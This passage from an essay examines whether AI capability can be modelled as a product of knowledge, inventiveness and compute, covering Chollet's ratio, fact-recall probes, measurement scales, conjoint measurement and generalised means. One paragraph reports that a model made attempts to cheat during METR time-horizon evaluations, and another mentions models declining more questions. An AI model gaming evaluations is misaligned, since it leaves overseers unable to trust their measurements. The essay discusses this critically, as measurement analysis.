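Cotton-Barratt also imagines the opposite of the naive genius, a system that reasons about as well as the best language models of early 2025 but was trained on everything civilisation would know after a few hundred more years of progress. Using it would be like having access to a more advanced civilisation's library. He considers both systems conceivable but unrealistic.

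These examples show that knowing a lot and thinking well are different, but neither system would have one without the other for long. If the genius can save its conclusions, it adds to what people knew in 600, so Cotton-Barratt distinguishes a version that learns from one that resets after every session. Similarly, a reader in 1600 with a library from 2000 would have found calculus, statistics and the randomised trial in it, and would have become much better at solving new problems. A model that learned from books from the future would presumably pick up the methods in them too.

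### Chollet's ratio

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, takes a stricter view, on which knowledge shouldn't count as intelligence at all. His reason is that developers can get a high score on any task they know about in advance, by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. The resulting system may be useless at anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task, the formula is roughly:

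intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system does the task after learning. Generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1, is how far a good solution must differ from the simplest one that would have worked in training. Priors are the share of the information in a good solution that the system has from the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Chollet averages the result over many tasks, giving more weight to the valuable ones.

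Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task. One starts with 10% of the information in the solution and receives another 30% during training, so its skill is divided by 0.4. The other starts with 60% and receives another 20%, so its skill is divided by 0.8 and its score is half as high. Its real score would be even lower, because a task counts as less difficult for a system that starts closer to the solution.

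In K × I × C, extra knowledge raises the total, while in Chollet's ratio it lowers the score unless skill rises to match. Much of this conflict is about words. Chollet's "intelligence" is close to I, and his "skill" is closer to S, the intelligence of the whole system. The same formula rearranged is:

skill = intelligence × (priors + experience) / generalisation difficulty

Rearranging Chollet's definition to make skill the product of efficiency (inventiveness) and information (knowledge) doesn't support the multiplicative framing, because anyone can turn a quantity into a product by defining one factor as a quotient. For example, the distance a car covers is its average speed multiplied by the time, even if it spends half the journey in traffic. The rearranged formula would be informative about the world only if efficiency stayed the same as knowledge grew, so that a system with twice the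 information acquired twice the skill. Chollet's definition doesn't require that.

Compute doesn't appear in the ratio. A system that learns a game in a second on a phone scores the same as one that needs a month in a data centre, if both start with the same information, receive the same information and play equally well. Chollet mentions efficiency in computing, time and energy as possible additions, but thought in 2019 that efficiency with information was the most useful for researchers to measure. He doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning skills efficiently, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

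In the same paper Chollet proposed a test, ARC, based on knowledge that people are probably born with, about objects, other agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. It leaves out language and anything else people have to learn. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, gives a score of 99.9% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reported in the announcement that the model used actions more efficiently than a human baseline on 96% of the levels.

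This is strong evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience. It is weaker evidence about Chollet's full ratio, which divides by priors as well as experience. Under his 2019 rules, nobody should use such a test to compare people with systems that have more built-in knowledge, and a language model has already been trained on much of the internet before it starts each level.

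### Measuring what a system knows

Researchers have come closest to measuring K directly by counting facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used controlled datasets of simple facts, such as the capital of the United States, to measure how much information a language model can store, and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimated was more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Later work put the figure nearer 3.6 bits per parameter.

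Capacity sets only an upper limit on what a model knows, since a large model may have learned very little. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured what models had learned by asking them 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to extremely obscure. Li removed questions that a model could answer by calculation. Li's example of a fact that has to be stored is the year in which a Chinese university's hacking contest began, which a model cannot work out by reasoning.

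The results separate factual knowledge from reasoning surprisingly well. Among models of the same size, newer ones scored hardly any higher on factual knowledge than older ones, gaining about 0.1 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, which relies much more on reasoning, scores rose by about 2 points a month at the same size. If knowledge and reasoning were the same thing, they should have improved together.

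More thinking time didn't add much knowledge either. Li compared 30 models with versions of themselves that reason at length before answering. The average gain was 2.3 points, but individual results ranged from a loss of 11 to a gain of 17. The benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions. Extra inference compute seems to help a model recall facts it has stored, but doesn't supply the ones it lacks.

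This measure underestimates what some models know, because they decline to answer when they aren't sure. Claude Opus's score dropped from 73.5% to 61.9% between versions 4.6 and 4.8, and Li thinks more frequent refusals explain this better than lost knowledge. A list of facts also leaves out much of what K is supposed to include, such as knowing how to set up an experiment, and anything a model could look up.

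What it means to double K also depends on whether we count facts by bits stored or by questions answered correctly. A model with ten times as many parameters can store ten times as many bits, but in Li's data it answers only about 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly, because the facts it adds rarely appear in text.

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) approached the problem through training. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so their smallest compute budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million on 5 billion.

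Roberts and colleagues trained models at nine compute budgets and looked for the best model size for each skill. At a given budget, larger models did best on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more data did best at writing code. To check whether this only reflected how much of each subject was in the training text, they varied the mixture. With equal shares of relevant data, the best model for factual questions still had more parameters than the best model for code. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code, which fits Li's later results.

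Their experiment is good evidence that knowledge and at least one kind of reasoning respond differently to the same compute. But code is only a proxy for reasoning, and they had enough compute to vary the mixture only at the smallest budget. Writing ordinary code also doesn't require much inventiveness, since a model can reason reliably through a familiar kind of problem without having an idea that nobody has had before.

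### Measuring inventiveness

The best evidence of inventiveness is a result that neither stored knowledge nor brute force could easily produce. In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, was that certain polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up through brute force.

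Nobody had published the answer, so the model couldn't have memorised it. Brute force was unlikely to find it, so compute alone doesn't explain the discovery well either. That leaves something that deserves to be called inventiveness, although the model also needed a great deal of existing algebra. To measure I, researchers would need more than a single discovery. They would have to know how often the model fails at comparable problems, and how much compute and human guidance each attempt takes.

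Models do less well on everyday research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Reusing ideas mostly takes knowledge, so these results suggest that models with enormous knowledge can still have fairly low inventiveness.

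The same study shows that a general benchmark score may be a poor guide to this. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable. Poor judgement could explain some of the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

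*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested judgement of ideas directly by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance, and the third, Astra, scored below it.

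With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result in August was barely better than guessing. The lower scores in November don't show that newer models have worse judgement, but they do make it unlikely that models' judgement has improved as quickly as their mathematics. However, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that when experiments provide feedback, Claude Opus 5.5 chooses them more efficiently than human experts do.

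Inventiveness therefore seems to include at least two abilities, finding a solution that someone can check and recognising a good idea before anyone can check it. Current models are far better at the first. A single value for I would have to average the two, and the right weights would differ between a mathematician looking for a counterexample and a laboratory deciding what to study for the next five years.

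### The factors produce one another

Even with perfect tests, the factors would still depend on each other, because training uses compute to put knowledge into a model's weights. A company that trains a larger model on more text uses more C and ends up with more K. Within limits, it can also spend less on training and more on inference, so the same budget can go toward different factors.

Knowledge also includes ways of thinking. A model trained on thousands of proofs by induction learns the method and can use it on a statement that nobody has proved before. Assigning that improvement entirely to K or entirely to I would be arbitrary. Chollet has the same difficulty classifying what people are born with. The brain's machinery for navigation could count as knowledge about space or as a specialised way of learning, and he calls the choice subjective. The choice greatly affects his ratio, because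 he divides by innate knowledge but treats innate ways of learning as part of intelligence.

The boundary between inventiveness and compute is not fixed either. If a new algorithm solves a problem with half the operations, one researcher may record a doubling of inventiveness and another a doubling of effective compute. Either method is fine, but a forecaster who takes the inventiveness figure from the first and the compute figure from the second will count a twofold gain as fourfold.

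Factors don't have to be independent to be useful. Workers build machines, but economists still count labour and machinery as separate inputs because a factory owner can buy another machine without hiring anyone and see how output changes. Knowledge, inventiveness and compute can be separated in practice if someone can change one while holding the others fixed long enough to measure the effect.

Inference compute is easy to isolate, since the same model can think for a minute or an hour. Knowledge is reasonably easy to isolate, because researchers can give a model a reference library without altering its weights. The library has to contain facts and not methods, or it will raise inventiveness as well. Inventiveness is the hardest to isolate. AlphaGo's engineers could rewrite its search algorithm without changing its networks, but in a language model most of the ability to reason is in the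 same weights as the facts. Li's comparison of old and new models comes close to isolating inventiveness, because it holds size fixed and finds similar factual knowledge. It doesn't hold training compute fixed, so some of the gain in reasoning may come from longer training.

Dependence between the factors also affects how fast their product can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that K rises with the square root of C. Quadrupling compute then doubles knowledge, so S rises eightfold with no change in inventiveness. But if compute stopped growing, knowledge would stop growing too, and a forecaster who had treated them as separate trends would have expected K to keep rising.

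## Is intelligence a quantity that can be multiplied?

Even if researchers could separate knowledge, inventiveness and compute perfectly, multiplying them would make sense only if each were a quantity. Many numbers are labels or ranks instead. Room 400 in a hotel isn't twice room 200, and a team that finishes fourth in a league isn't half as good as the team that finishes second.

### Rankings, equal steps and true zeros

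In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by what their numbers mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes his scheme, and three of his types matter here.

| Scale | Example | What the numbers show | Changes that lose no information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal (a ranking) | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Which mineral is harder | Any that keep the order |
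| Interval (equal steps) | Celsius | Whether two rises in temperature are equal | A new unit and a new zero |
| Ratio (a true zero) | Kelvin, kilograms | How many times hotter or heavier | A new unit only |

An object at 60°C is about 10% hotter than one at 30°C, not twice as hot, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, so the ratio is no longer two. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, they are about 333 and 303, which gives the 10% difference.

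"Twice as intelligent" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, and so does the claim that doubling compute doubles S. IQ has no true zero because it measures how far someone is from the average of a reference group, which psychologists chose to set at 100. If they had chosen 1,000 and kept the same spread, scores of 70 and 140 would become 970 and 1,040 without any loss of information. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal distances relative to other people, but they may not be equal increases in ability.

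### The case against a quantity of intelligence

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December 2026 essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, goes further and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. It relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that a quantity must be not only ordered but additive, meaning that larger amounts consist of smaller ones. Two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank, but nobody knows an equivalent way to add one person's intelligence to another's.

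Michell complained that psychologists built tests that produce numbers without first checking whether there was a quantity to measure. Specialists still dispute this. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter, cites Sijtsma's view that taking the complaint seriously would require major changes in psychology.

The essay finds the same mistake in forecasts about AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has claimed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources put into it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, then extrapolated. School grades rank children, but the difference between preschool and high school can be treated as an amount only if everything a child learns in between lies along one dimension.

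One of the essay's examples partly undermines its argument, because it suggests that an attribute researchers can only rank today may turn out to be a quantity. Corundum is one step above topaz on the Mohs scale and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The Mohs scale only records which minerals scratch which, so these ratios come from other ways of measuring hardness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* also mentions. Similarly, people could tell hot from cold long before physicists connected temperature to the motion of particles.

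People worked out how to measure hardness and temperature. The most ambitious attempt to do the same for intelligence, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, has so far not produced a stable ranking. According to the essay, Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that changing the reference machine used to judge simplicity can move AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, from the top of the ranking almost to the bottom.

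Defenders of a single quantity usually cite the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that children's results on different mental tests were correlated. He attributed this to a general factor that psychologists now call g. The correlations have held up for more than a century, and the essay accepts them. But in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same correlations can arise without a general factor. If separate abilities help each other develop, a child who gets better at one tends to get better at the rest. For example, a bigger vocabulary makes reading easier, and children learn new words by reading.

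The correlations are therefore good evidence that people can be roughly ranked, but not that they have different amounts of one thing. They may not justify even a ranking of AI systems. When Li compared models of the same size, newer ones were much better at reasoning tests but hardly any better at recalling facts.

### Why a ranking can't tell a sum from a product

Suppose that researchers can only rank results. They give an AI system one of two reference libraries and one of two reasoning methods, keeping compute fixed. The libraries have knowledge levels of 1 and 2, and the methods have inventiveness levels of 1 and 3. If the true rule is a product, the four combinations come out like this:

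| Knowledge | Inventiveness | Product | Logarithm of product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.79 |

In the last column, the better library adds 0.69, the better method adds 1.10, and the two together add their sum, 1.79. Both columns put the four combinations in the same order, so someone who sees only the order can't tell whether the factors multiply or add.

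Statisticians call the extra effect of changing two things at once an interaction. In the product column, the better library adds 1, the better method adds 2, and both together add 5, so the interaction is 2. In the logarithm column it is zero. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), Perline, Wright and Wainer ask whether an interaction can be removed by rescaling the results without changing their order. For a product of positive numbers, it always can, by taking logarithms.

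The same freedom affects claims about growth. If S doubles every year, going from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, it grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, going from 0 to 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. If only the order of the numbers means anything, neither description is more accurate.

### Conjoint measurement

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out how to construct scales with equal steps from rankings alone, using a method called conjoint measurement. It applies when two things together determine a third, as the temperature and pressure of a gas determine its volume. A physicist could rank the volumes at different temperatures and pressures and, if the ranking followed certain patterns, construct scales for temperature and pressure without already having a way to measure volume.

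For AI, the method would work roughly as follows:

1. Choose several libraries and several reasoning methods, and run every combination on the same task.
2. Rank the results from worst to best.
3. Check that a library that beats another with one method never loses to it with a different method.
4. Check a subtler pattern called double cancellation.
5. If the ranking passes, look for numbers for the libraries and methods whose sums reproduce it.

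Double cancellation involves three libraries, A, B and C, and three methods, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose that A with method 2 does at least as well as B with method 1, and that B with method 3 does at least as well as C with method 2. Then A with method 3 must do at least as well as C with method 1. The reason is simple if the factors add:

A + 2 ≥ B + 1

B + 3 ≥ C + 2

Here each letter or digit stands for the value of that library or method. Adding the two lines puts B and 2 on both sides, so they cancel and leave A + 3 ≥ C + 1. A ranking that breaks this pattern can't come from a sum, however anyone rescales it. Passing both checks is weaker evidence, because some rankings pass and still don't fit a sum, as Perline and colleagues point out.

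Conjoint measurement answers part of Michell's complaint. Researchers can test whether the factors behave like quantities by examining the trade-offs between them, without joining minds together the way rods are laid end to end to measure length. They can also compare the step from library A to library B with the step from method 1 to method 2 in the same unit.

The ranking doesn't show whether S is a sum or a product, though, since every sum on one scale is a product on another. Even if we assume S is a product, the ranking doesn't show whether the better library doubled S or quadrupled it, because the products 1, 2, 3 and 6 have the same order as their squares, 1, 4, 9 and 36, which are also products.

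Rankings can also reveal more complicated rules for combining the factors. Suppose that S is K + I × C, so that compute helps inventiveness but does nothing for knowledge. When C is 1, a system with K at 3 and I at 1 scores 4, and a system with K at 1 and I at 2 scores 3. When C is 10, the first system scores 13 and the second scores 21. If S were a simple sum or product, giving both systems more compute could not reverse their order. Tversky (1967) treated the general problem, in which the researcher proposes a combining rule and looks for values of the factors that would make it produce the observed ranking.

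Psychologists already use something similar to score tests. In the Rasch model, which Perline and colleagues present as a form of conjoint measurement that allows for chance, the probability p that someone answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability, a, and the question's easiness, b:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Without the logarithm, the formula becomes a product:

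p / (1 − p) = eᵃ × eᵇ

So the same model multiplies or adds, depending on whether the researcher works with odds or their logarithm. In this model, "twice as able" could mean having twice the odds of answering each question correctly. If one person has a 50% chance on one question and a 20% chance on another, someone twice as able would have chances of 67% and 33%.

That definition is useful only if the model fits the data, and even then someone has to choose odds as the quantity to double. Perline and colleagues tried the model on records of 490 released convicts, using nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether each person had finished school, in place of test questions. Its estimates of the convicts' chances of completing parole had a correlation of 0.997 with those from a more general conjoint method. But six of the nine items changed in relative difficulty between high and low scorers, which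 the model doesn't allow. So the close agreement between the two methods doesn't show that the data have the structure both assume.

### Outcomes that settle the question

Whether the factors multiply becomes an empirical question once the outcome is measured in units people care about, such as the number of discoveries. Suppose an AI system makes 10 discoveries a year. A better library alone raises that to 20, and a better reasoning method alone raises it to 30. With both, the system should make 40 discoveries a year if the gains add, or 60 if they multiply. Taking logarithms would turn the multiplication into addition, but the result would then predict the logarithm of the number of discoveries instead of the number itself.

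Whether intelligence can be multiplied may depend on which output is measured. A computer with twice the processing power can find twice as many square roots in an hour, but it can't forecast the weather twice as far ahead, because small errors in the starting data grow until they make the forecast useless. Compute might therefore multiply one useful output and only add a little to another. Anyone who claims that superintelligence is a product of knowledge, inventiveness and compute has to specify which output they mean.

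A scale with a true zero can also give unreliable numbers. METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. A horizon of 20 hours is twice one of 10. *The Automated Understudy* (Notes from the Circus, August 2026) reports that METR got three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts to cheat. The horizon was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so the scoring rule could easily matter more than the choice between a sum and a product.

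A factor that can be zero provides another way to test whether the factors multiply or add, because zero has no logarithm. If inventiveness is zero, every library produces nothing when the factors multiply, but a better library still produces a better result when they add. In this case, a ranking of the results is enough to distinguish the two rules.

Compute is the clearest example of a factor that can't simply be added to the others, because a system with no compute produces no answers, however much it knows. But this is only weak evidence that the factors multiply. A sum might still fit well over the range of compute that people actually use, and a rule in which the scarcest factor sets the limit also gives zero without compute.

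### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that the outputs can be combined into one number, and measuring them one at a time doesn't answer that objection. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" intelligence because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. A system may be superhuman at one task and make an error few people would make on a similar one.

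This matters for growth because only a quantity can grow exponentially. If systems can't be ranked from less to more intelligent, intelligence can't be the quantity that grows.

Which of two systems counts as more intelligent can depend on how their scores are combined. If one scores 90 in mathematics and 10 in judgement, and the other scores 45 in both, a simple average favours the first by 50 to 45. Multiplying each system's scores and taking the square root favours the second by 45 to 30. Someone who thinks bad judgement ruins good mathematics will prefer the second method, but someone who can hire a person with good judgement will prefer the first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every such formula has a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

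The weights don't matter when one system beats another at every task, because any sensible weighting ranks that system first. So a machine that outperformed people at nearly everything could count as superintelligent without anyone assigning it a number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely, because machines built differently from people will probably keep some weaknesses that people don't have. Their argument about scales doesn't depend on this prediction.

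They also say that any weighting of crystallised against fluid intelligence is arbitrary. This is convincing for intelligence in general, and it is awkward for a formula that multiplies knowledge by inventiveness. For a particular output, though, an experiment can show how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. If a chemistry model with a worse reasoning method and a better library finds as many useful compounds as one with the reverse, the better library makes up for the worse reasoning in that job. In a law firm, one difference may matter much more than the other.

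Their objection therefore rules out a general-purpose S but allows one product formula for drug discovery and another for AI research, though it doesn't show that either would fit. Their view also rules out dismissing AI over one absurd mistake, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A machine's high score on an IQ test also proves little.

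### A word that changes meaning

A growth argument that names its output can still fail if the meaning of "intelligence" changes along the way. Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom's book shifts between three meanings: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning.

Bostrom's argument for rapid growth, as Fodor reads it, begins with the first meaning. This is Good's point that a machine better than people at intellectual tasks would also be better at designing machines. The argument then moves to the second meaning, because the growth equation needs a number:

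dS/dt = r × S

In Bostrom's equation, intelligence (S) grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which gives exponential growth. Fodor argues that if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there is no single S to put in the equation. If it is a single quantity like IQ, Fodor argues, a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at building better AI.

A reader who replied to Fodor suggested that an AI could improve several variables at once, and the mathematics supports this. Suppose that an AI has two skills, programming and designing experiments, which both start at 1, and that each gains 10% of the other's level every year. Both reach 1.1 after one year, 1.21 after two and about 2.6 after ten. The skills grow exponentially even though the example includes no general quantity called intelligence. Van der Maas's explanation of test scores, the strongest rival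 to a general factor, involves similar feedback, because separate abilities help each other develop.

Each skill still needs its own scale, but that is much easier to provide. Programming skill could be measured by the number of working programs finished in a week, and skill at designing experiments by the reciprocal of the compute needed to reach a reliable result. Researchers would have to measure whether real skills help each other this much.

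The other half of Fodor's dilemma has a similar answer. A growth argument can start from the ability to improve AI, without showing that a high IQ brings that ability. But then the argument is only about growth in that ability. Anyone who concludes that the system will also cure diseases, win elections or escape human control has to show that better AI research leads to those abilities too.

People still skip this step. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (September 2026) complains that podcast guests go from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", then to machines that pursue a future of their own choosing. Fodor's objection holds against that argument, and against anyone who measures progress in AI research and reports it as growth in intelligence. It doesn't show that rapid growth in intelligence is impossible.

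### Individual ability and the power to achieve goals

Another objection accepts that a mind's abilities might be measurable, but distinguishes them from the power to achieve goals. Human brains are no larger today than they were 20,000 years ago, and some groups back then may have had larger ones. Yet modern people can send a spacecraft to the Moon, which takes factories, fuel, instruments and institutions as well as clever engineers. On this view, most of the increase in human power came from better tools and more shared knowledge, and better minds alone would speed up progress much less than Good expected.

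Recent economic history seems to support the same conclusion. Computers kept getting faster and storing more, but the world economy's average growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

Individual ability changed very little over those 20,000 years, so we can't tell from history what would have happened if it had risen a hundredfold. The economic figures are also a poor guide to systems that can do research, because the computers of the 2010s could do only narrow parts of it and people did the rest.

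The distinction still holds, and it creates a problem for the remedy of measuring outputs. Cures per year depend on laboratories and patients as well as on knowledge, inventiveness and compute. If a company doubles both its compute and its laboratory space in a year and finds four times as many drugs, someone using a formula without a term for laboratories would attribute the whole increase to compute. A researcher could avoid this by holding laboratory space fixed or by measuring an output that needs no laboratories, such as mathematical proofs, but a result from pure mathematics may not apply to medicine.

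## How do a sum, a product and a weakest-link rule differ?

The factors might add or multiply, the scarcest one might set the limit, or they might make up for each other only partly. One formula covers all of these cases, so choosing a combining rule largely means choosing a single number in that formula.

### One formula for all three rules

The formula is the generalised mean. For three factors it is:

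M = ((K^p + I^p + C^p) / 3)^(1/p)

M is the result of raising each factor to the power p, averaging the results and raising that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. When p is −1, M is the harmonic mean, which gives a car's overall speed when it drives equal distances at different speeds. The formula is undefined when p is 0, because 1/p has no value there, but as p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, the cube root of K × I × C. As p falls without limit, M approaches the smallest factor.

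Suppose a system has knowledge of 4, inventiveness of 1 and compute of 16. The table shows M under each rule, first with these values and then with either the strongest or the weakest factor doubled.

| p | Rule | Elasticity of substitution | M | Compute doubles | Inventiveness doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary average | Infinite | 7 | 12.33 (up 76%) | 7.33 (up 5%) |
| 0.5 | In between | 2 | 5.44 | 8.33 (up 53%) | 6.11 (up 12%) |
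| 0 | Geometric mean | 1 | 4 | 5.04 (up 26%) | 5.04 (up 26%) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.34 (up 2%) | 3.69 (up 62%) |
| Falls without limit | Smallest factor | 0 | 1 | 1 (no change) | 2 (up 100%) |

If doubling either factor costs the same, the average favors buying more chips, the harmonic mean favors looking for better ideas, and the geometric mean favors neither. Doubling all three factors doubles M under all five rules, so the rules differ only when the factors grow at different rates.

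The third column comes from economics, where the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. For the generalised mean it is:

σ = 1 / (1 − p)

Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to knowledge. A developer who wants the highest M for the money would use four times as much compute per unit of knowledge if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, the developer wouldn't change the mix, because extra compute is useless without matching knowledge. The value of σ for AI research therefore matters a great deal if one input stops growing.

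The rules also differ when one input is zero. If the system in the table had no inventiveness, M would still be 6.67 at p = 1 and 4 at p = 0.5, but it would be zero at p = 0 or below.

A practical advantage of the product is that the choice of units hardly matters. If compute is measured in units a hundred times as large, C falls from 16 to 0.16, but every system's product also falls by a factor of 100, so comparisons between systems stay the same. In a sum, the same change makes compute count for much less than knowledge. Under the weakest-link rule, it changes the weakest factor from inventiveness to compute. Both of these rules need a common unit, and nobody has one for knowledge, inventiveness and compute.

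### Exponents matter as much as multiplication

The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as the plain product K × I × C, but it grows much more slowly. Doubling one factor doubles the product and raises the geometric mean by only 26%. Both are special cases of a weighted product:

S = K^a × I^b × C^c

The exponents determine how fast S grows when all three inputs improve together. Each exponent is 1 in the plain product and one third in the geometric mean. The elasticity of substitution is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't determine this growth rate.

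| Each exponent | Tenfold gain in one factor | Tenfold gain in all three | Time for S to double if each factor grows 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 2.4 years |
| 1/3 | 2.2 times | 10 times | 7.3 years |
| 0.1 | 1.26 times | 2 times | 24 years |

With exponents of 0.1, a tenfold gain in one factor raises S by only 26%. The factors still multiply, but S takes 24 years to double, while a plain sum of the same factors would double in about seven. The plain product outgrows the sum in this example because its exponents add up to 3, not because it multiplies. The cube of the sum, (K + I + C)³, would grow just as fast.

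Unequal exponents also change how much of one factor is needed to make up for a loss of another. Suppose inventiveness has an exponent of 1 and compute an exponent of 0.1. A system that loses half its compute can make up for it with 7% more inventiveness, but one that loses half its inventiveness needs 1,024 times as much compute.

Economists call the weighted product a Cobb–Douglas function, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who tested it against data on a country's output, labour and machinery in the first half of the twentieth century. Economists usually estimate the exponents from data. Writing S = K × I × C assumes that all three exponents are 1, and this assumption needs at least as much justification as the choice to multiply.

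### Averaging ten abilities

The most detailed dispute about combining rules in AI concerns AGI, and it involves ten abilities instead of three factors. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a descendant of Cattell's division between crystallised and fluid intelligence, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and the total is the "AGI score".

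| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The comparison with an educated adult provides the common unit that the three factors lack. But Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that putting two scores on a scale from zero to one doesn't make a 0.05 rise in each an equal improvement. The scale also stops at the human level, so it can track progress towards AGI but can't show how far a superintelligence has gone beyond it. GPT-5 already gets full marks for mathematics, and a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis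 would get the same score.

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article about the framework by people involved in the project, describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. That description depends on adding scores for separate abilities. Within weeks, Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, objected in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that an average lets exceptional ability in some areas hide complete failure in others. Fourati argues that a general intelligence has to be at least adequate at everything essential.

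Fourati applied the generalised mean to the same ten scores. He also proposed a combined measure, which averages M over every value of p from −1 to 1, so that nobody has to pick one. By the ordinary average, GPT-5 gets 58%. By the geometric mean it gets 16%, and by the combined measure 24%. The corresponding figures for GPT-4 are 27%, 0% and 7%. (His 58% comes from the first release of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gave GPT-5 5 points for working memory in its summary but only 4 in its detailed results. They later corrected the total to 57%.)

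### Where the 16% comes from

The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is easy to check. Leaving out long-term memory storage and using the uncorrected score for working memory, the other nine multiply to:

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072

The tenth score is zero, so the product and the geometric mean of all ten are also zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with a small positive number, or floor, of 10⁻⁶. The product is then 9.072 × 10⁻⁹, and its tenth root is 0.157.

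He introduced the floor to keep the calculation from collapsing and suggested that it could represent the lowest ability a test can detect. But no test in the framework can detect a millionth of an educated adult's ability, and the result depends heavily on the floor he chose.

| Floor | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (a true zero) | 0% | 0% |
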